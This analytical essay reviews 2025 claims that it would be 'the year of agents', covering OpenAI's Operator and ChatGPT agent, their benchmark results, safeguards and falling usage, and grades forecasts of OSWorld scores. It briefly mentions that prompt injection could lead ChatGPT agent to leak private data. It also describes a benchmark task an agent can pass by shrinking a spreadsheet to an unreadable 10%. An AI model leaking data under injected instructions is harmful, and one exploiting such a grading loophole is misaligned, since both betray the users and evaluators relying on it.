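The best-known version of the claim came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Reflections*, a blog post from early January 2025, he wrote that 2025 might bring the first AI agents to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". He worded the prediction cautiously, using "may", referring only to the first agents, and putting "join the workforce" in quotation marks. But it came straight after a much bolder statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, and many readers remembered the prediction as bolder than it was.

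Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more definite. At Davos on 21 January, Weil said that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. "We're going to be able to do that, no question," Weil said, according to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). The headline's phrase does not appear in the remarks Axios quotes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote something closer to it on X two days later: "2025 is the year of agents." Kowatek's *Meet OpenAI’s Operator, an AI agent that navigates the web for you* reproduces that post.

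Weil repeated the claim in March and added that users could have ChatGPT "go off and do a bunch of work", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025*. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

Altman's prediction is about the output of companies, while Weil's is about what one product would be able to do. Weil spoke two days before OpenAI released Operator and presumably knew what was coming. Brockman gave a year in his post but no event that would make his prediction true or false.

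At the Operator launch, Altman defined agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently". Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, quoted the definition and called the term "notoriously vague". Altman's definition covers both a program that clicks through a shopping site and one that writes code or researches a report without using a graphical interface.

### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it worked in its own browser on a remote machine rather than in the user's. The user typed a request and could take control at any point. Users could also save frequent requests, such as restocking groceries, and run several tasks at once.

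The model behind Operator combined the vision of GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, against 22.0% for Claude three months earlier and 72.4% for the students. OpenAI also reported two tests of web browsing. On WebArena, which uses private copies of shops, forums and similar sites, the model completed 58.1% of tasks and people 78.2%. On WebVoyager, which uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps, it completed 87.0%, though OpenAI said most of those tasks were fairly simple.

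Agents built specifically for web browsing had already scored 57.1% and 87.0% on the same two tests. OpenAI's advance was matching those scores with a model that used only a screen, mouse and keyboard, and so could also operate desktop programs.

Operator stopped for the user more often than the agent OpenAI had tested. In an OSWorld example that it published, OpenAI gave the model full authority to act and told it, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." Operator handed control to the user for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and it was supposed to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email. On email and financial sites, the user had to watch it work. It was also trained to refuse bank transactions and decisions about job applications. These precautions were sensible for a new product, but they meant that Operator could work independently only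 between checks.

OpenAI also published the results of giving Operator the same request ten times, for eight requests.

| Request | Successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Find a map of bear habitats on Britannica, then summarise and save three linked pages | 10 |
| Enter a shopping list in a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of popular American songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Look for a deal on a particular soda at Target | 9 |
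| Find a London concert hall to hire, with hints about how to use the site | 8 |
| Find the same concert hall without the hints | 3 |
| Format a short text in an unfamiliar online editor | 4 |
| Find a townhouse in Seattle that meets several conditions | 3 |

Operator succeeded in 57 of the 80 attempts, or 71%. Its pass^5, the chance of five successes out of five, is 47%. OpenAI chose the requests to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so neither figure estimates how well Operator worked for customers. The variation between requests is more informative, since it shows that Operator could repeat simple steps in a familiar app every time but made many mistakes when editing text and did poorly in software that rarely appeared in its training.

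Both concert hall requests specified space for 150 people, the same day, a price under £90 an hour, parking and wheelchair access. The more successful one also included a finishing time and an instruction to check the site's filters. A user who knows to mention the filters has already worked out how to use the website, which is a large part of the task.

OpenAI acknowledged these limits, saying that it did not yet expect the model to perform reliably in all situations and that Operator had trouble with slideshows and calendars. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) that all the launch demonstrations involved tasks that were already easy without an agent, and summed them up as "slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order grocery deliveries".

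By July, the model had also lost its lead. In the OSWorld-Verified results that Yutori copied, it scored 31.3% with up to 50 actions per task, while a model from the University of Hong Kong and the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored 34.1% with the same limit. The test had changed since OpenAI reported 38.1%, and OpenAI had found that its model scored higher when allowed more actions, so the drop does not mean that OpenAI had exaggerated.

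### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which it built into ChatGPT. Many of the requests people had typed into Operator were research questions, better suited to deep research, another OpenAI tool. Deep research could read widely and write a long report, but it could not click through a website or log in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes the new agent as a combination of the two tools.

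The new agent had a virtual computer with a visual browser, a faster text-only browser, and a terminal. It could also use APIs to reach services such as Gmail. For example, it might read a user's calendar through an API, look up the people in tomorrow's meetings in the text browser, and use the visual browser only for a site that needed clicking. This made it more useful than Operator but a less direct test of predictions about operating a screen, because it could often avoid using the screen.

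OpenAI reported no OSWorld score when it announced ChatGPT agent. It reported 68.9% on BrowseComp, 17.4 percentage points more than deep research, but BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online. The reported benchmark closest to using office software was SpreadsheetBench, which tests spreadsheet editing. ChatGPT agent scored 35.3%, or 45.5% when it could edit the spreadsheet file directly, while people scored 71.3%. Microsoft's Copilot in Excel scored 20.0%, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI graded its agent in LibreOffice on a Mac, while the Copilot figure came from Excel on Windows.

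One OpenAI test bears directly on Altman's prediction. The company gave the agent tasks from a range of occupations, such as analysing an urgent-care provider's competitors or drawing up a detailed loan repayment schedule. Expert judges found its work as good as or better than a skilled person's in roughly half the cases. This was a striking result for mid-2025, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, and an employer who does not know which documents fall short still has to have someone check them all.

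ChatGPT agent kept most of Operator's safeguards. It required the user to approve every purchase and supervise certain critical tasks, such as sending email, and it refused to make bank transfers. OpenAI warned that prompt injection could cause it to share private data, and that the risk was greater than with Operator because the new agent had more tools and more users.

Independent accounts of how well it worked are mostly unflattering anecdotes. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. One failure cannot establish a failure rate, but this one fits with Anthropic's advice to developers that summer to have Claude use keyboard shortcuts if drop-down menus gave it trouble. OpenAI also put an agent mode into Atlas, a web browser it released later in 2025. When Ars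 Technica tried the agent mode, automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes, as the site recalled in *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

Other companies also released screen agents in 2025. In May, Google offered some paying subscribers Project Mariner, a browser agent it had first shown in December 2024. Anthropic kept improving Claude, and Amazon put Nova Act on general sale in December. By the end of the year the best system had just passed the students' score on OSWorld-Verified, so agents were quickly getting better at using computers even though OpenAI's products had disappointed.

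### Four million users, then fewer than one million

According to The Information, a technology news site, four million paying subscribers a week used ChatGPT agent at its peak, around the time of its launch, but fewer than one million did a few months later. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion.

The Information reported that the agent missed an internal goal of reaching 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users. It is unclear which users OpenAI meant. The agent's four million users were about 11% of the 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT, but 0.6% of the 680 million who used it each week. Even if every subscriber had tried the agent, it would have reached about 5% of weekly users. OpenAI must have either meant paying users, in which case the agent met the goal briefly and then fell far short, or expected to offer the agent to people who did not pay.

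Use may have fallen for reasons other than unreliability. The Information's source, a person with knowledge of the project, said that people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. Most subscribers could also send it only 40 requests a month. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also lists speed, reliability and security among the problems. These explanations overlap, because people have little reason to work out what an agent is good for if they have to watch it, wait for it and then check what it did.

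Operator's website closed on 31 August 2025, seven months after its launch, according to Wikiwand's *OpenAI Operator*. ChatGPT agent lasted longer, but OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer projects that OpenAI launched in July 2026. That month, OpenAI also announced that Atlas would stop working in August.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show what became of Weil's two examples. In August 2026, ChatGPT Work became able to complete tasks on some websites that require a login, and OpenAI suggested using it to fill out passport renewal forms. It still asks for confirmation before completing a reservation or a payment. That same month, a feature separate from ChatGPT Work began showing available tables from OpenTable, Resy and Yelp in ordinary chats, where the user picks a time. OpenAI had done something similar for shopping in September 2025,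 when it let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. For some of the errands that made Operator famous, OpenAI thus ended up connecting ChatGPT directly to businesses, so the model didn't have to click through their websites.

### What counts as an agent

Willison had called the word "agent" vague in January, but on 17 October he accepted that 2025 was the year of agents. The next day he listened to an interview in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that working agents would take about a decade. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) attributed the apparent conflict to their different definitions of the word.

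Willison defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop, as a coding agent does when it edits and reruns a program. He wrote that agents that were "really good" at this were "here already".

Karpathy had in mind an agent "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". By that standard, he said, agents "just don't work". They were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input, could not do computer use, and did not remember what people told them. He said it would "take about a decade to work through all of those issues". Willison agreed that human replacements of this kind were not arriving in 2025.

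Karpathy was not very satisfied with coding agents either. They had been little help with nanochat, a small copy of ChatGPT that Karpathy wrote in about 8,000 lines of code. The agents were good at routine code that is common on the internet, but they kept misreading nanochat because it did some standard things in an unusual way. The criticism is fair, but it is weaker evidence of how useful the agents were to an ordinary company, because most commercial programming contains far more routine code than nanochat does.

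Karpathy based his estimate on intuition from 15 years of watching predictions about AI, and said the remaining problems felt like ten years of work. He pointed out that researchers had pursued agents too early before, when they trained AI systems to play Atari games in the hope that this would lead to general ability. He expected progress to continue at roughly its past rate and to require improvements in many areas at once, including data, hardware and algorithms.

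Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disputed both assumptions in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He argued that a large improvement in one area can make up for a lack of progress in another, and that progress would speed up because investment was huge and AI was already helping with AI research. He wrote that a decade "seems like an eternity", but that the estimate would be less strange if Karpathy meant AI that could do everything an employee does.

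Mowshowitz called the claim that 2025 was the year of agents "at least premature". He thought it was defensible only for coding, and somewhat confusing even there. He suggested that 2026 might be the year when people would start to get a lot of value from agents across a variety of tasks. Outside coding, he thought agents were held back less by a lack of intelligence than by missing context and particular failures, "especially around computer use details". He expected that companies could fix many of these problems quickly if they put in the work.

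By contrast, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, told Newport that large language models would never be able to deliver what the companies had promised. "They're building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools," he said. If Marcus is right, more training on drop-down menus will not help much, because the weakness is in the model itself.

The scores since then support Mowshowitz's view on this point. Language models raised the best result on OSWorld-Verified from 61.4% in September 2025 to 90.2% in August 2026. Marcus could reply that short test tasks differ from the work that companies promised, and that agents lack reliability. Both points are reasonable, but a general barrier to operating software should have shown up in short tasks too.

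### Coding agents and screen agents

The slogan was about right for coding agents. Newport, who thinks the predictions failed, concedes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become impressively good at multi-step programming problems. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released its Codex agent that spring, though Newport places this progress before 2025. In November, Claude solved 80.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Willison and Mowshowitz treated coding as the strongest case for the slogan.

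Programming suits agents unusually well. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that coding has "the perfect workflow", while other office work is "10 times messier". Code is mostly text and comes in separate pieces, and an agent can quickly test whether a change has worked, as with the SWE-bench bugs.

The slogan was too early for agents that operate a screen, if it meant that they would work dependably. In 2025 people could buy such agents, which could sometimes fill a shopping basket. But OpenAI's agents needed supervision, had trouble with ordinary web pages and lost most of their users. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, had described similar agents as impressive but unreliable. Axios found that businesses hesitated to hand much work to models that still made mistakes.

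Weil's prediction was right on the most literal reading, because Weil had said only that ChatGPT would be "able to" do the chores and had set no success rate. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI described as the first chance for users to have ChatGPT take actions on the web, arrived in July 2025. The March version, that users could send ChatGPT off to do a bunch of work, was too early if it meant work that nobody had to supervise.

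Altman's sentence is hard to test because "may" makes it nearly impossible to refute, and he did not say which jobs he had in mind or how to measure a material change in a company's output. It looks about right if programmers' tools count as agents joining the workforce, and too early if he meant agents doing general office work. Newport read it the second way, which is a natural reading of "join the workforce". He took it to mean that people would assign projects to an agent as they would to an employee, and concluded that none of this had happened.

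Brockman's slogan is also ill-posed, and people could easily reuse it when 2025 ended. OODA Loop's *CEOs at Davos are buying into the agentic AI hype* reproduces a January 2026 report from Davos that includes the line "This will actually be the year of agentic AI." Mowshowitz's suggestion of 2026 is a little more precise, since he said that people would be using agents for a variety of tasks, but he didn't specify how much value they had to get from them.

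Karpathy's ten-year prediction runs until about October 2035, so it is still open. One obstacle he listed, computer use, is already much smaller. His claim that agents could not do it was an exaggeration even in October 2025, when Claude was completing three-fifths of OSWorld's short tasks. By September 2026 OpenAI was also selling an always-on agent called a dot, which looked more like the intern he described. It has its own cloud computer and a memory shared with the user's ChatGPT account, and users give it a goal and decide what it may do alone. A harder test is whether it can learn a job over several months, as an intern does. Karpathy's date depends on that at least as much as on computer use.

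## Numerical forecasts for the end of 2025: a survey, two markets and AI 2027

While executives were calling 2025 the year of agents, other people were forecasting specific OSWorld scores, which are far easier to check. On the published figures, respondents to a large survey underestimated the scores, small groups on two forecasting sites came very close, and the scenario *AI 2027* was about a month too early. But XLANG Lab, which makes OSWorld, repaired the test halfway through the year, so the results came from a different version than the one people had made forecasts about.

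### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to predict progress in 2025 on five benchmarks and several wider measures, such as AI companies' revenue. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Of the 421 participants, 352 predicted the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025.

Most participants found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These participants were probably more likely than most people to expect too much of computer-use agents.

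AI Digest gave survey respondents the students' score and the best agent's score so far, 24.5%. That agent, OSCAR, was built on GPT-4o and had the help of marks drawn over the buttons and fields in each screenshot. Later screen agents worked without these marks.

The median forecast was 60%, and the actual result was 72.6%. Participants had expected a rise of about 36 points in a year, but the actual rise was 48. A system named CoAct-1 had already scored 60.8% on the repaired test by 28 July, five months before the median forecaster expected any system to reach 60%.

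The survey closed three days before OpenAI launched Operator, which scored 38.1%. That release covered nearly two-fifths of the distance from 24.5% to 60%.

Among participants who explained their forecasts, those who predicted high scores tended to see OSWorld's tasks as engineering problems that researchers would solve with enough time and effort. Those who predicted low scores tended to think the tasks depended on combining language with vision, which language models were bad at. Epoch AI thinks the second group exaggerated the problem because agents can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen, which few people knew when the survey was open. Their forecasts could therefore have been wrong even if they were right about how poorly models saw.

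Participants could also give an 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Of the 127 valid intervals for OSWorld, 85.8% contained it. This is only weak evidence that participants had good judgement and were slightly too cautious, because all 127 intervals concern a single event, and one surprising release in December could have made dozens of them miss together. Epoch AI corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its analysis, but the appendix with the intervals still gives the old figure, so the share that contained the corrected result may be different.

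The old figure is the score of Claude Opus 4.5 working alone. The new one, 72.6%, is the score of a system that combined Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Aigazine. The new figure is the right one to use because AI Digest had asked about the best AI system. The median forecaster was off by nearly thirteen points, but would have been off by six on the old figure.

The participants underestimated progress on some benchmarks but not others. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. It was seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as people who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third overall, reported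 overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark. A participant could therefore rank near the top without forecasting computer use well.

### Metaculus and Manifold

The same question appeared on Metaculus, a site that pools people's forecasts, and on Manifold, where traders bet mostly with play money. In February 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 70.8% from ten people. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 62.3% to 80.1%. By June, the median was 72.3%, from eleven people. The latest estimate is 71.9%, from twelve.

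All three medians are within two points of the result. The February forecasters had an advantage over the survey's participants because they could use Operator's score. They may also have expected progress to slow near the students' 72.4%, which would explain why the median stayed so close to it. If so, they were right partly by accident, because nothing prevents an agent from scoring higher than the students. With ten or twelve people, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy was skill and how much was luck.

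Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* bet on ranges. Manifold ran one version for prizes that traders could cash out, and closed it on 12 February 2025 when it gave up such markets. Nine traders had taken part, and their bets implied these probabilities:

| Best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 | Probability in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| 24.5% to 40% | 5% |
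| 40% to 50% | 9% |
| 50% to 60% | 11% |
| 60% to 70% | 18% |
| 70% to 80% | 21% |
| 80% to 90% | 24% |
| 90% to 100% | 13% |

The median of this spread is about 74%, again very close to the result, but the traders were far from sure. They gave the correct range only a 21% chance and put a quarter of their probability below 60%. The range they thought most likely, by a small margin, was 80% to 90%, which was too high.

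The play-money version continued and attracted 34 traders. Just before the market closed, traders gave the 70% to 80% range a probability of 83%, and Manifold resolved the market to that range on 17 January 2026. Those late odds are weak evidence of foresight, because the year was over and the traders were mostly arguing about which scores counted.

### The dispute over the Manifold result

Manifold's rules made AI Digest the judge of the result. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote both the survey and *AI 2027*, made AI Digest's decisions. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he explains that he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the survey's leaderboard for that reason. There is no sign that he favoured anybody, but the same decision settled both the survey and the market, so their agreement is not independent evidence that they used the right score.

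The traders' first problem was whether scores from OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the test, should count. One trader, Josh You, argued that they should not, because testers had not measured them to the same standard as earlier scores. Lifland agreed at the time. He said he would probably ask OSWorld's makers for a score on the original version and, if they had none, either estimate one or cancel the question. AI Digest eventually used a score from the repaired version, 72.6%.

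That choice was defensible because the official leaderboard now showed the repaired version by default, and another trader doubted that anybody would run the old one. An estimate would have replaced a public number with one person's guess. But the choice differed from the one Lifland had described to bettors.

The traders also had to decide whether the winning system had broken the rules by making several attempts. The rules banned pass@k, which counts the best of k attempts, because the students had one try each and could not see how the test would grade them. The winning system's settings included "N=10", which suggested it chose among ten attempts.

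A trader called prismatic argued that this was allowed because the system had no access to the test's checker and had to commit to one result. That argument is sound, since a customer's agent could also make several attempts and submit the one it judged best. Prismatic also said that the attempts shared a plan and branched partway through, so only one finished. That claim is more doubtful, because *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) lists a similar system from October as "bBoN (N=10)", and "best of N" normally means choosing among N complete attempts.

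Even without the checker, ten attempts are an advantage the students did not have. They are also practical only where a mistake does no harm or the machine can be reset. This works for editing a spreadsheet, where an agent can keep the best of ten copies, but not for sending an email.

Another rule, which might have caused more trouble, barred a system from spending more on computing than a person would earn for doing the same task equally well. The students took a median of just under two minutes, which would cost about $1 at a wage of $30 an hour. If the system made ten full attempts at a task of that length, each would have to cost less than ten cents. Nobody in the discussion gave a cost for the winning system.

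Some traders had looked at the leaderboard's default view, which listed only single models, and had missed the combined systems. If AI Digest had excluded the winning system, the best remaining score would have been below 70%, and the market would have paid out on the next lower range.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems become good enough to automate AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Its OSWorld forecasts are in the footnotes, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum with the first part of the story.

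The mid-2025 chapter of AI 2027 describes agents that companies advertise as personal assistants, for jobs such as ordering a burrito or adding up the month's expenses. AI 2027 forecasts that these agents would score 65% on OSWorld, compared with 38% for Operator. It forecasts 80% for Agent-1, a model that OpenBrain finishes training in late 2025 and releases in early 2026. One footnote puts a typical skilled non-expert at 70%, but another treats 80% as equal to a skilled non-expert.

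An early check, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), found that the best score in mid-July, 45.2%, was 20 points below the forecast. One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August. He accepted that the text never made this clear and that the middle of the period was a natural reading.

The gap shrank quickly. Two weeks after the July check, XLANG Lab published a score of 60.8% for CoAct-1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on 29 September, and on 3 October Agent S3, built on GPT-5, reached about 70% by choosing among ten attempts. The best score passed 65% about a month after AI 2027's intended date. The July post's guess that the scenario's benchmark targets might take six months instead of three was exactly right for OSWorld, since 3 October was six months after the scenario's publication.

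*Checking in on AI-2027*, written that week, called the forecast remarkably accurate. A commenter objected that a delay of a month or more is large for a forecast made only five months ahead. The objection has some force, but AI 2027 had predicted a rise of 27 points in those five months, and a forecast that agents would stay near Operator's level would have been much further off.

A stricter reading excludes CoAct-1 and Agent S3, because the footnote is about agents that companies advertise to the public, and researchers had built those two systems around other companies' models. In late July the best general-purpose model on its own was Claude Sonnet 4, with 43.9%. Claude did not pass 65% until Opus 4.5 came out in late November, nearly three months after the forecast date. The forecast was too early on both readings, but on the stricter one the delay was more than half as long as the forecast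 period.

If the rule about the end of a period also applies to "early 2026", the deadline for 80% was the end of April 2026. Agents had passed 80% by June, so that forecast was too early by two months at most. In the story, OpenBrain has the model some months before it goes on sale. Outsiders can't check whether a real company privately had such a model at the end of 2025, when the best public score was 72.6%.

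*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places ten months after publication would take a little over fifteen months.

The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the authors grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups, getting between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower figures because they consider computing power a weaker sign of how capable AI is becoming. One of the slowest measures was how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to readers on the AI Futures Project blog, the authors said this measure had arguably made the grade unfairly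 harsh. They had set its starting point too high in April 2025, before a trial found that AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down.

The published grading of AI 2027 has no separate figure for OSWorld, but the dates allow a rough one. AI 2027 allowed 150 days for the best score to rise from Operator's 38% to 65%. If researchers' systems count, the rise took at most 183 days, or at least 82% of the predicted pace, which is closer to schedule than the rest of the scenario. Without those systems it took about 235 days, or 64% of the predicted pace, which is about as far behind schedule as the rest.

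Lifland and his colleagues have said that the scenario was faster than their median expectation, though close to what most of them considered the single most likely timeline. Some readers thought that building a story from the most likely outcome at each step makes it run fast. If each of ten steps will most likely take a month but could take three, the whole chain will usually take longer than ten months, because a step can run two months late but not two months early. This is a good reason to expect the later chapters to slip. It is a much weaker excuse for the OSWorld forecast, which AI 2027 presented as a forecast in its own right and which looked only five months ahead.

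AI 2027 was more accurate about what the agents would be like to use. It predicted that the assistants of mid-2025 would ask users to confirm purchases, bungle tasks and struggle to attract many users, which is a fair description of ChatGPT agent.

### Why the measure moved

XLANG Lab's repair took about ten people two months. Some tasks had broken because websites had changed. Shopping and travel sites had begun to block automated visitors, and an internet speed test site had removed the export button that one task required. Other tasks had been faulty from the start. In one, the set-up script moved the cursor down a document before the word processor had finished loading, so the agent started in the wrong place.

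Repairs like these can raise or lower scores. Scores should rise where the team accepted more correct answers, such as a different spreadsheet formula with the same result, or gave partial credit for some documents that the old scripts would have failed. But the team also added restrictions to some instructions, such as using only a program's built-in features, which could lower scores by ruling out shortcuts that used to work.

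Few models have published scores on both versions. The figures below come from Manifold's traders, XLANG Lab and Anthropic.

| Model | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.2% | 43.9% |
| Operator's model, up to 50 actions | 32.6% | about 31% |
| Operator's model, up to 100 actions | 36% | about 31% |

Sonnet 3.7 gained eight points and Operator's model lost up to five. The repair may not be the only cause. Anthropic and OpenAI had measured the original scores themselves, while XLANG Lab ran the new tests with its own software for connecting the models to the computer. A model could lose points simply because that software suited it less well.

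The test also kept changing. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld found that the July update had altered most of the instructions and that the team had changed another 10% since. XLANG Lab, however, says it mainly changed the grading scripts and edited instructions only when it had to. Either way, scores recorded several months apart on the repaired version may not come from quite the same test.

About 10% of the tasks rely on live websites. One is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend, and the script that grades it checks for particular elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's code. If TripAdvisor redesigns the page, every agent fails the task, however good it is. Another 10% or so have serious errors, a rate that Epoch AI considers normal for AI benchmarks. A few are too easy to pass. In one, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big, and an agent can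 pass by shrinking the page to an unreadable 10%.

Many instructions are also ambiguous. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left, which could mean moving the box or only the text inside it. On two of the slides, the box also belongs to a group. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the task hopelessly unclear, while the other guessed the intended answer. Office work does require guessing what colleagues mean, but an agent can operate the program perfectly and still fail by guessing wrong.

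The most important finding for forecasts about computer use is that agents can do much of the test with little or reduced use of the graphical interface. Epoch AI's reviewers judged that an agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely by typing commands, and can replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. They saw Claude Sonnet 4 download software for editing spreadsheets through code, even though its set-up included no special tool for running code. CoAct-1, which led the leaderboard in July, was designed to combine clicking with programming.

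An agent that completed all of the 45% of tasks that are scriptable would need to complete only about half of the rest to reach 72.6% overall. Real agents fail some scriptable tasks too, so they must complete more than half of the rest to reach that score.

### How much the changes affect the verdicts

All these forecasts were about a score, so they can be right even if the score measures computer use poorly. The change of version is a bigger problem. One way to test the verdicts is to assume the repair shifted the best systems' scores by as much as it seems to have shifted Sonnet 3.7's or Operator's, then estimate what the best systems would have scored on the original test.

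| Forecast | Predicted score | Published score | If the repair added 8 points | If the repair took away 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 64.6% | 77.6% |
| Metaculus in February, end of 2025 | 70.8% | 72.6% | 64.6% | 77.6% |
| Manifold in February, end of 2025 | about 74% | 72.6% | 64.6% | 77.6% |
| *AI 2027*, end of August 2025 | 65% | 60.8% (late July) | 52.8% | 65.8% |

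The verdict on the survey is the most robust. Its median was too low in every column, by five to 18 points. It would have been about right only if the repair had added eight points to scores and AI Digest had also excluded systems that combine several models. The median would then be compared with Opus 4.5's 66.3% minus eight points, or 58.3%.

The forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold were about right, but the table is not enough to judge their accuracy more precisely. On the original test, their medians might have been off by as much as nine points. Manifold's payout was especially sensitive to small changes in the result, because a shift of less than three points would have moved it into the 60–70% range.

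*AI 2027*'s forecast of 65% for August is the hardest to judge. On the original test, the best system might already have reached that score by late July, or it might have been 12 points short. Sonnet 4's score changed less, by under two points, which suggests that the best system's score was nearer the middle of that range. If so, the forecast was slightly too early. The scenario's forecast of 80% for early 2026 is uncertain for the same reason, and a difference of a few points would be enough to change the delay from weeks to months.

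## Photoshop, flights and taxes: forecasts about named tasks, May 2025 to December 2026

On 22 May 2025, seven weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with two Anthropic researchers: Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning, and Trenton Bricken, who studied what happens inside a model as it works. Patel named everyday tasks and dates and asked whether an AI would manage them, which an OSWorld score doesn't show. They were sure about photo editing, flights and expense reports but hedged about taxes. Eleven days later, Patel published their answer about taxes as a firm forecast, without the hedge.

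### What Douglas and Bricken expected

Douglas told Patel that software engineering agents were roughly where he had expected, but that he had "expected them to be a little bit better at computer use". He called this a "temporary lapse". Nobody had recorded the earlier prediction, so the size of the miss is unknown.

Patel asked why reliable computer use should be months away rather than many years. Google researchers had trained a language model on two trillion words in 2007, and useful chatbots appeared fifteen years later. Perhaps the clumsy computer-use demonstrations of 2025 were at the same early stage as that 2007 model.

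Douglas answered that computer use was not fundamentally different from software engineering. Models could already see the screen, mark out objects on it and reason about difficult ideas. He thought computer use differed only in being "slightly harder to pose into these feedback loops than math and coding". Reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, which tests provide for code. Douglas also thought the labs had neglected computer use because coding was more valuable and easier to improve, and because researchers had more respect for an AI that beat them at a mathematics contest than for one that could build a spreadsheet model.

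Patel then asked for concrete predictions.

| Task | Date | Douglas's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apply three effects in a row in Photoshop, selecting a particular photo | May 2026 | "Totally" |
| Book flights | May 2026 | "Yeah, totally" |
| Click through TurboTax, a popular tax program | May 2026 | "I think yes" |
| Do Patel's taxes unsupervised | May 2026 | Not "with a high degree of trust" |
| Fill out receipts for company expense reports, reliably | End of 2026 | "Absolutely" |
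| Do all of Patel's taxes reliably, including searching his inbox | End of 2026 | "If someone cares about it" |
| Tell the user which points it is unsure about | End of 2026 | Yes, but "somewhat tricky" |

Bricken was a little more cautious about errands on the web. He recalled that an early internal version of Claude's computer use had planned a camping trip very well, navigating what he remembered as a government booking site. But he thought agents still lacked "the nines of reliability", meaning the improvement from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, on an internet full of cookie banners and other obstacles.

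Douglas first said that an AI would do taxes if someone at one of the labs cared about it. Patel objected, "That's not a real prediction." Bricken thought it was, because the work was not that hard once somebody connected the agent to the necessary accounts. Douglas estimated that one person could solve this kind of problem in a month. When Patel asked again about the end of 2026, Douglas said somebody would have to care about training a model to interpret the tax code correctly. He expected the model to make mistakes, and asked how many Americans' returns Patel himself would get wrong. Patel thought he would get the typical one right.

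### Patel's firmer version and his own bet

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) wrote that the two researchers "expect reliable computer use agents by the end of next year". By his account, a user should then be able to tell an AI to do their taxes. It would search their email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to people for missing invoices and decide which purchases were business expenses. It would ask the user about doubtful cases and submit Form 1040, the main US income tax return, to the Internal Revenue Service.

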